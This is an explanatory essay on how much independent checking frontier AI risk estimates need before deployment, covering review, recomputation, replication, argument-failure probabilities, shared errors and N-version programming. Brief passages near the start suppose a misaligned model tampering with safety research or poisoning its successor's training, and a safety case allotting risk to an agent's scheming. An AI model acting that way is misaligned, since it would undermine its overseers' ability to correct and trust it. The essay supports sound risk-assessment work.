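# How much independent replication risk calculations should get before a frontier AI model is deployed

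## What a risk estimate is and the different ways to check one

Before companies release a powerful new AI model, they estimate how likely it is to cause severe harm. The result usually reaches outsiders as a short phrase, such as "very low", supported by a long document. The company's chief executive, a regulator, or a hospital thinking of buying the product may then have to decide whether to rely on that estimate, and few of them can redo the work themselves. They depend on *independent checks*, which are examinations of a risk estimate by people who did not produce it. These range from a few days of careful reading to a new study done from scratch, and different kinds of check find different mistakes.

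A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones, which is roughly how *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term. Laws instead set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. The *developer* is the company that trains the model.

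*Deployment* means putting a model to real use. This includes public release, but developers also use new models for their own research and code, often before anyone outside has access. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) worry most about "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data and evaluating other models, where a misaligned or compromised model could tamper with safety research or poison the training of its successor. A check that finishes on the day of public release may come too late for the first deployment. SB 53 treats release and internal use as separate decisions. According to the National Law Review, developers have to review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Outsiders see less about internal use. Summaries of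 the risk assessments for it go to a state office in confidence, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous or relevant to safety. The result depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, admitted in an October 2024 entry in the public history of its safety policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and testers keep the best attempt. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

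A *risk report* is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the company's publicly released models and any internal model it considers significantly riskier, in certain respects, than those in earlier reports.

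### A conclusion and an argument

A *risk estimate* consists of a stated probability, bound or verbal level for a specified harm, and the argument that supports it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows safety engineering in defining risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The harm therefore has to be specified, and a level such as "very low" means little without it.

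The argument behind a risk estimate is easy to overlook because the conclusion is so much shorter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, several of which have subclaims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the ways harm could occur. No experiment can establish a claim like that, but if it is false, the stated risk level may have little support. The chance that the argument fails in this way matters more when the stated risk is smaller.

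A reviewer can agree with a risk estimate but dispute the argument for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that one risk was "very low but not negligible" but objected to the reasoning in several places. An estimate can also change when the developer's confidence changes. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) raised the company's assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents.

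*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue for safety, describes the aim of a risk assessment as building an argument, inside the company and outside it, that the system will be safe. People who set out to argue for a conclusion are good at finding arguments for it, even when they act in good faith, which is a fair reason to want someone else to check their work.

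### Estimates and bounds

A risk estimate can be either a *best estimate*, which is the value the evidence best supports, or an *upper bound*, which is a value that the true risk should not exceed, at some level of confidence.

Two analyses of the same trial can produce quite different estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, which taken alone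 suggests that AI slightly reduced people's chances. But because only nine people finished, the 95 per cent interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling the results of all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A developer with these data could truthfully write "no significant difference", "about 1.4 times", or "probably no more than 2.6 times". Someone deciding on a release should usually ask for the last, because most of the harm from a wrong estimate comes from underestimating the risk.

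Bounds have another convenience, which is that they add. *Safety cases* are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example for an imaginary company. The company has to show that harm without human malice has a probability below 1 in 20,000. It divides such harm into harm from an AI agent's scheming and harm from mistakes, and allots 1 in 40,000 to each. The probability that at least one of them happens cannot exceed the sum of the two:

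P(scheming or mistake) ≤ P(scheming) + P(mistake) < 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/20,000

This holds even if the two causes are connected. The 1 in 40,000 is a target rather than a measured risk, and a further argument is needed to show that the company meets it. In the example, the argument about mistakes is left to a separate safety case.

### Four checks on one invented claim

Suppose that a developer wants to release a model and claims that it gives novices little help with a dangerous laboratory task, so releasing it adds very little risk of harm from that task. The evidence is a trial in which 120 novices attempted a harmless stand-in for the task. All of them had the internet, and half also had the model. The developer reports that ten people finished in each group, so the ratio of the completion rates is 1.0, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.45 to 2.2. The rest of its case is written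 argument that ten days in the laboratory were enough to show whatever help the model can give, and that novices are the people to worry about.

Suppose also that four things are wrong with this.

A *review* reads and criticises the argument without redoing the work. A careful reader will question the ten days, because nothing in the report supports that step. A determined person might keep at it for a year, and the model's help might add up. The reader can ask for evidence or for a weaker conclusion. Review takes the least work of all the checks, and it is good at testing the steps that have no number in them. It is also what Anthropic's policy means by external review. The company asks reviewers to comment on whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk, but not to run anything again. But a reviewer has to accept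 the printed figures more or less as they stand, and "ten in each group" looks plausible.

A *recomputation* repeats the calculation with the same data and method. An analyst obtains the raw records and the spreadsheet, counts again, and finds that the formula for the group with the model left out the last two rows. Both people in those rows had finished, so the true count is twelve against ten, which makes the ratio 1.2 and the top of the interval about 2.6. Reading could not have revealed this error. The recount can't show whether these 120 people were typical, because it uses the same 120. A strict recomputation also doesn't test the method. Anyone who recomputed the main result of the real trial above would get 0.79 again, and would have no reason to ask whether the pooled analysis was the better guide.

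A *replication* repeats the experiment or test to produce new data on the same question. A second laboratory recruits another 120 novices and follows the same protocol. This time 21 people finish with the model and ten without, a ratio of 2.1. The first laboratory did not necessarily do anything wrong. Chance differences in who takes part and who is assigned to which group can produce a gap that large between the two results, and chance may have skewed the second sample in the other direction. Pooling the trials is sensible and gives 33 of 120 with the model against 20 of 120 without, a ratio of 1.65, with the top of the interval at about 2.7.

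The best estimate has risen from 1.2, after the recount, to 1.65, but the upper bound has hardly moved. A developer who had argued from the corrected bound, and had shown that even 2.6 times as many successes would leave the risk very low, would therefore have almost nothing to retract. A bound of this kind already accounts for an unlucky sample, though not for a faulty formula or for the person who works for a year.

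The replication also misses that person, because it copied the ten days along with everything else. The same problem arises when outsiders rerun a capability evaluation on the same model. This counts as replication because the model gives new answers, but the prompts, elicitation and scoring rules still come from the developer, including any flaws in them.

An *independent assessment* answers the same question with its own risk model, method and assumptions. A separate team sets the trial aside and starts by asking who might attempt the task if the AI model were available. Its list includes former laboratory technicians, who can already do most of the work but tend to get stuck at one or two steps. An AI model that helps them past those steps could add far more risk than one that helps beginners. The developer's data contain no error on this point, but they cover a different group of people.

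Of the four checks, this one is the most likely to find a missing threat, though a good reviewer might also have thought of the technicians. The team never opened the spreadsheet, so it would not find the two lost rows. If its answer differs from the developer's, somebody has to go through both arguments to find out who is wrong. If the answers agree, that may be because the team relied on the same trial or made the same assumption as the developer.

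### What people mean by "replication"

In ordinary speech "replication" covers all of this, and scientific usage is also inconsistent. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) catalogued how different fields use "reproduce" and "replicate". Some authors make no distinction. Others use "reproduce" for running the original data and code again and "replicate" for collecting new data, and a third group reverses these meanings. Barba traces the reversal to a 2009 workshop paper whose author gave little justification beyond "I think it reasonable." The Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main learned society, adopted the reversed meanings in 2016 and later changed them back, as *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) recounts. The meaning of either word in a computing paper can therefore depend on the year it was published.

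The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) tried to settle the matter by first asking whether anyone can check the result, whether the data and analysis support it, whether the same study would find it again, and whether it would appear in other settings. The committee used "reproducibility" for recomputing a result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each gather their own data. Its definition of "replication" covers both a faithful repeat of a trial and a new study that uses different methods. That is too broad for a risk estimate, because a faithful repeat would have missed the technicians.

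These vocabularies developed around measurements and computations. A risk estimate contains both, but much of it is argument, and people who call for independent replication of one often mean different parts of it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require enough material (prompts, code, scoring rules, the exact version of the model) for others to rerun the evidence. Where publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material. The rule would apply to papers that go beyond reporting a score and conclude that a model is safe enough. In the invented case, it would very likely expose the faulty formula. A biologist who asks for replication probably wants the second trial, while a legislator may only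 want a competent person with no stake in the company to read the estimate. A developer could satisfy any one of these people and announce that outsiders had replicated its risk estimate, without doing anything the others had asked for.

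## Why a very small risk figure depends on the chance that the argument is wrong

All four checks look for flaws in the argument behind a risk estimate, and an undiscovered flaw matters most when the estimate is very small. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why. It concerns reports that put the chance of some global catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. A careful team may well arrive at such a figure, but the figure is the chance of catastrophe if the team's argument is sound. Readers want to know the overall chance, which also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely catastrophe would be in that case.

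### The formula

Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". ¬A means that the argument is not sound, and the vertical bar means "given". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(¬A), or 1 − P(A), is the probability that it is unsound. P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so only the numbers that go into it are open to dispute.

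In the worked example the report gives one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so Ord and colleagues allow it a one in a thousand chance of failure. They also think the catastrophe unlikely even then, and give that one in a thousand too:

P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second product. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. Refining the figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Even if the team concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the total would still be one in a million.

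The team can account for some of the chance that its argument is wrong, for instance by adding a second line of argument in case the first fails. It can't account for all of it, because covering the possibility that the whole argument is flawed would take a further argument, which might also be flawed.

P(X|¬A) is easy to misread, because something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on his blog as *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), one reader imagined a paper saying he would not be impaled by a pink unicorn. The reader correctly pointed out that even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his risk of impalement is not therefore one in 10,000. The formula allows for this by multiplying the chance that the argument fails by P(X|¬A), which is roughly the risk a sensible person would have assumed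 without the report.

### When it stops mattering

The table keeps both failure numbers at one in a thousand and changes only the reported figure.

| Reported chance | Chance after allowing for argument failure | Share that comes from argument failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 99.9% |

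When the reported risk is 10 per cent, allowing for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong makes little difference. Even if catastrophe were certain whenever the argument failed, the total would rise only to 10.09 per cent. Someone with an estimate that high should worry about the risk itself before worrying about hidden flaws in the reasoning.

Argument failure contributes more risk than the reported figure once that figure falls below the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. This threshold is higher when the argument is less reliable. The imaginary company in the last section had to show that harm was less likely than 1 in 20,000, a much less demanding target than one in a billion. Even so, if its argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and harm has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring if it does, argument failure alone contributes a risk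 of 1 in 10,000, twice what the company can allow.

The correction is usually tiny in absolute terms, so the stakes matter too. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths, which justifies a good deal of checking, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues sort the ways an argument can fail into three. A *theory* is general background knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics or the accepted practice of a field. A *model* applies the theory to the case at hand, and whoever builds it has to decide what to include and what to leave out. The *calculation* works out the answer. Theories and models need only be adequate for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, but it will do for many problems. With T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for a correct calculation,

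P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The formula treats calculation mistakes as independent of the other two kinds of error. This is reasonable because people misplace decimal points whether or not the model is good.

Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as their example of a failed theory. Kelvin assumed that the planet was once molten and had been cooling ever since by conduction through solid rock. He used the rise in temperature with depth to calculate an age of between 24 and 400 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Ord and colleagues give the usual explanation for his error, which is that nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

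American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) argues convincingly that Kelvin went wrong by assuming a rigid interior, and that it is a myth that his error came from leaving out radioactive heat. In 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, and the radioactive heat produced in that layer would barely have changed his answer. John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, pointed out in 1895 that if the deep Earth churns like a fluid, it keeps supplying heat from below, and the same measurements then fit an age of two or three billion years.

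Perry challenged Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age without any new physics, so that estimate is better described as a failed model. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of a failed theory. He put it at 100 million years at most because gravity was the only plausible energy source anyone knew of, and nuclear fusion had not yet been discovered. The two estimates agreed, which no doubt reassured him.

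Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, as their example of a failed model. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Only 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, the only part the designers expected to react, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Although they understood the physics well enough to include lithium-7 in their model, they left it out, and it supplied most of the energy.

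Fallout overexposed about 665 people on nearby islands, according to *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), an official American history, and a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat died. The designers were expert physicists who knew they were setting off a hydrogen bomb, so skill and high stakes don't guarantee a good model.

The failed calculation was for the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a ground software file that gave the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, while the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. They meant the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, but it passed at about 57 kilometres, and it could not have survived below 80.

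A recomputation can raise only P(C), because it takes the theory and the model as given. Anyone who repeats Kelvin's calculation with today's best input values still gets between 24 and 96 million years. A second team at Los Alamos, given the same list of reactions, would have predicted about the same yield. In the last section's invented trial, a recomputation could have caught the two lost rows, which were a calculation error, but not problems with the ten days in the laboratory or the choice of novices, which were part of the model.

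If the theory, model and calculation each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the argument has about a three in a thousand chance of failing. A perfect recomputation would lower that to about two in a thousand. In the worked example, the total risk would fall from about three in a million to two in a million. That reduction is worthwhile, but the risk would still be two thousand times the reported figure.

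Recomputing a figure also doesn't catch every calculation error. An analyst who accepted the orbiter's thruster file as input would have repeated the mistake. Someone had to check the software that wrote the file to find it. Navigators had another warning, because their estimates of the path from only one kind of tracking data consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than their other estimates did. Nobody resolved the disagreement. In SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed its checks' failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

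### How often arguments fail

Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One analysis of the danger from a particle collider needed about 30 steps to reach its bound of two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent. Ord and colleagues say that this would easily overshadow the estimate. Strictly, that depends on P(X|¬A) as well. For the two in a billion to remain the larger part of the total, the chance of disaster after a failed argument would have to be below about one in 1.5 million. Someone might be able to defend such a number, but the 30 steps do nothing to establish it.

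Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they looked at errors elsewhere to estimate figures like one in 10,000 or one in a thousand.

"Probing the Improbable" estimates how often scientific arguments are wrong, starting with how often published papers are retracted. The raw rate in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database, was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For arithmetic errors, the paper uses data from hospitals, where people try hard to get simple calculations right. The median study found errors in about 5 per cent of drug administrations, and between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors concerned the dose, which gives a dose error rate of 1 to 2 per cent. The paper's guess is that risk analysts do better,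 though not by many orders of magnitude, and make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. It also cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which 11 per cent of statistical results were flawed, and audits that found errors in about 88 per cent of working spreadsheets.

This is weak evidence. Most errors do not overturn a conclusion, and those in the two journals were largely mistakes of rounding and transcription, which are much more common than flaws that invalidate a safety case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) nevertheless uses the journal figure to suggest that a collider's safety assessment has roughly a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of being in error.

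Retractions are a closer measure of argument failure, but newer data make them harder to use. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* gives an average rate of about 11 per 10,000 papers for 2000 to 2024, which is close to one in a thousand. But that rate includes retractions for misconduct, and sources differ on how many are for honest error. Ord and colleagues relied on a study that attributed 62 per cent of retractions to honest error. A later count of 2,047 retracted biomedical papers, cited in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, put honest error at 21 per cent and misconduct at 67 per cent. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, misconduct played a part in 101 of the 105 retractions from 2023. If about a fifth of the 11 retractions per 10,000 papers were for honest error, the rate would be about two per 10,000, though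 the two figures describe different sets of papers. However, journals retract only papers with problems that someone has noticed and thought serious enough. Retractions therefore can't settle whether the true rate of serious honest error is above or below one in a thousand.

Readers of Schneier's blog also objected that an average error rate does not fit a document many experts have checked. This is a fair reason to start with a below-average error rate for a heavily checked argument, but it is hard to say how far below. Ord and colleagues mention a collider safety argument with a gap that went unnoticed for five years of operation.

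Better measurements have appeared since. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Scientists usually report a measurement with an uncertainty, so one can ask whether two measurements of the same thing differ by more than their uncertainties allow. Bailey divided the difference between each pair by their combined uncertainty:

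z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measurements and u₁ and u₂ their uncertainties. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, z would exceed 5 in about six in ten million comparisons. In fact, z exceeded 5 in 2.0 per cent of comparisons in medicine, 2.4 per cent in particle physics and 3.3 per cent in nuclear physics. The figure was 12 per cent in studies where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Even for the properties of stable particles, which are easier to measure, it was 0.7 per cent.

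Bailey's figures show how often careful people leave something important out of their stated uncertainty, which is closer to what a user of risk estimates needs than a count of typing errors. For example, during the first five years of one large collider at CERN, nobody suspected that leakage currents from local trains were disturbing a key measurement. On Bailey's figures, an analyst who uses the bell curve to turn an error margin into a very small probability could be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands or more. However, Bailey did not count failed arguments, and a large disagreement shows only that at least one of the two teams was too confident.

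### Objections

If the argument might be wrong, the true risk might be lower than the report's figure as well as higher. Ord and colleagues agree that this holds in general, but reply that when the reported figure is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower, and almost any value of P(X|¬A), the probability of the event if the argument is wrong, will be larger. For an event that a report calls nearly certain, the same reasoning lowers the probability. The reply is sound for very small figures, but not for every cautious one. If engineers report an upper bound of one in a thousand for something most people would have put at one in a million, a flaw in their work is no reason to raise the estimate.

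Some critics think the reasoning forbids everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so there must be some chance that the argument for pencil safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster. *Not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel. One of Schneier's commenters pressed the point with a parody about "pencilets", which turn all matter into pencil if one falls fast enough. He gave the physicists' rebuttal a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, gave pencilets a one in ten chance of being real in that case, and announced millions of expected deaths. (His numbers actually give about 60,000.)

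The parody's mistake is to set P(X|¬A) at one in ten. If the physicists' rebuttal turned out to be wrong, there would still be no reason to believe in pencilets, so P(X|¬A) would be minute. But the parody is a fair criticism of anyone who chooses P(X|¬A) without giving a reason, and the one in a thousand in the worked example was an illustration with no evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the value should be for a real collider. Another commenter objected that multiplying unknowable probabilities produces uninformative answers. That seems to me a logically sound criticism of the one in a million figure, but it doesn't support the one in a billion. Anyone who wants to keep the one in a billion, and who grants a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong, has to hold that P(X|¬A) is below about one in a million and defend that claim separately.

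*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which holds that a large enough possible harm deserves attention even at a low probability, considers the same worry about AI. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This answers people who would dismiss the subject, but it does not settle how far to trust a developer who estimates a very low risk from a particular model. The formula applies fully to that estimate.

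Ord and colleagues accept that any argument could be wrong, but they don't think this makes the situation hopeless. A second, independent argument reduces the chance of failure, by an amount that depends on whether the two could share an error. The remaining risk can be acceptable if P(X|¬A) P(¬A), the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, is small enough for the stakes.

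Finally, the reasoning applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself, which may contain a mistake. Its authors work out what would follow. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right:

(0.9 × 10^-9) + (0.1 × 10^-6) ≈ 10^-7

A reader who thinks they are probably wrong should still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

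## How much a second calculation adds when errors are shared

If two teams each produce an argument with a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the second team repeats every mistake the first one makes, that chance is still one in a thousand, and the second argument reassures people without reducing the risk. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, depending on what the two teams have in common.

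### Three kinds of independence

Independence of *people and interests* depends on who the checkers are, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Independence of *data and inputs* means the checkers gathered their own evidence. Independence of *method* means they worked out their answer in a different way, for instance with their own model of how the harm could happen.

A check can have one of these without the others. A consultancy may use an independent method, building its own risk model, but still have an interest in pleasing the developer, which hired it and can drop it next year. A university group with no ties to the developer may accept the developer's test results and so repeat any mistakes in them. The second laboratory in the invented trial had its own staff and volunteers, but it copied the developer's ten-day limit. Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun came from different methods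 and measurements, but he chose the assumptions for both.

An analyst with no stake in the answer finds it easier to report bad news, but can still make an honest mistake, such as leaving out lithium-7 when calculating a bomb's yield. Independence of interests is the easiest kind for outsiders to confirm, because they can check contracts and payrolls, but this gives them little evidence about whether two calculations share an honest mistake.

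### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that each calculation has a probability p of being wrong, and that a fraction β of those failures are common to all the calculations. The chance that every one of n calculations is wrong is then about

P(all n wrong) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Extra calculations shrink only the second term. With p at 1 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures in common (β) | One calculation | Two | Three |
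|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

When one failure in ten is shared (β = 0.1), a second calculation cuts the chance of error from 1 per cent to 0.108 per cent, but a third cuts it only to 0.100 per cent. If the second team uses a different method and this halves β to 0.05, two calculations leave a 0.059 per cent chance of error, which no number of repeats at the old β could match. After the second calculation, changing the method therefore reduces the chance of error more than another repeat does.

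In the worked example of Ord and colleagues, the estimated risk was about one in a million after allowing for possible argument failure. A second argument with β at 0.1 would lower that estimate to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported one in a billion.

The formula assumes that the calculations are equally reliable, that a shared mistake affects every one of them, and that other mistakes are independent. It also assumes that somebody notices when the answers differ and works out which is right. The navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed that this last assumption is optimistic. With p at 1 per cent and β at 0.1, exactly one of two calculations is wrong about 1.8 per cent of the time. If whoever settles these disagreements chooses the wrong answer one time in ten, that adds 0.18 percentage points of error, more than the 0.108 per cent chance of error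 under the formula.

Some engineers design systems to respond safely when two programs disagree, without choosing which one is right. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps. If the programs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected, and the aircraft could still land safely using backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs gave different results. A developer could similarly treat a disagreement between two risk estimates as a reason to delay deployment.

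The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts two unrelated mistakes as a failure even though they would often produce different numbers, which would reveal an error. Comparing the results is less likely to reveal an error when they are phrases, because two arguments with quite different flaws can both conclude that a risk is "very low".

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

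Nobody has measured β for arguments about catastrophic risk. The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests,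 and the experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number expected if the failures had been unconnected. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed this to the students' grasp of geometry, not to the specification.

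Their published counts also show that a second program would have been very useful. When one program failed on an input, another picked at random failed with it about 1.8 per cent of the time. If failures had been independent, that rate would have been 0.05 per cent. The programs were therefore far from independent, but a second one would still have exposed about 98 per cent of the first one's failures. The rate varied widely between pairs. One program accounted for half of all the failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs, written on the other side of the country, failed on all of them.

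The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They objected that the classroom programmers had worked without proper discipline or testing, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They added that UCLA's more careful experiments had found few identical faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* pointed out that Knight and Leveson's programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. UCLA had also counted identical faults without testing statistically whether the programs failed together, and different faults can make programs fail on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety than Knight and Leveson's short one. Meanwhile, a NASA group that included one of the critics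 had tested 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Stricter development may well reduce the number of mistakes, but their critics had no data showing that it makes the remaining mistakes independent. Still, Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and concluded only that independence did not hold for it.

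In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two of them failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and this mistake appeared across programming languages and across AI systems from different companies. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It also corrected for one program that had failed on 10,469 inputs. It could not help when two members of a group had the same flaw, and some groups still failed on 419 inputs.

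### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the chance of failing together that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even teams that work in complete isolation will usually fail together more often than that.

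Suppose that one input in ten is hard, that every program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.1 per cent of inputs, ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson's counts are consistent with this. A program picked at random failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. The failure rate rose to 1.8 per cent on inputs where another program had failed, and to about 8 per cent where two others had, because each failure was a sign that the input was hard.

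That 8 per cent also means that a third program would usually have caught what the first two missed, so the β formula understates how much a third calculation of this sort adds. It assumes that every team is certain to make a shared mistake, whereas a hard problem only makes the mistake more likely. The formula is more accurate for flaws that every team inherits, such as a threat missing from a list they were all given.

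Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to be reliable where the other is not. Two different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If method B's hard inputs in the example above are a different tenth from method A's, the two never fail together, whereas three programs that all use method A would still fail together on 0.01 per cent of inputs. This is the best theoretical reason to spend money on a different method before another repeat of the same one.

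It is much harder to show that two real methods have independent errors. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence for life-critical software, where the acceptable failure rate may be one in a billion per hour. The same difficulty applies to a risk estimate of one in a billion.

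### Two arguments for one safety claim

Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two lines of argument, or "legs", in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much this helps for an idealised safety system that should fail less than once per thousand demands. One leg is statistical testing, which needs an *oracle*, a way to tell whether each output is correct. The other is a proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, even though the two legs look very different.

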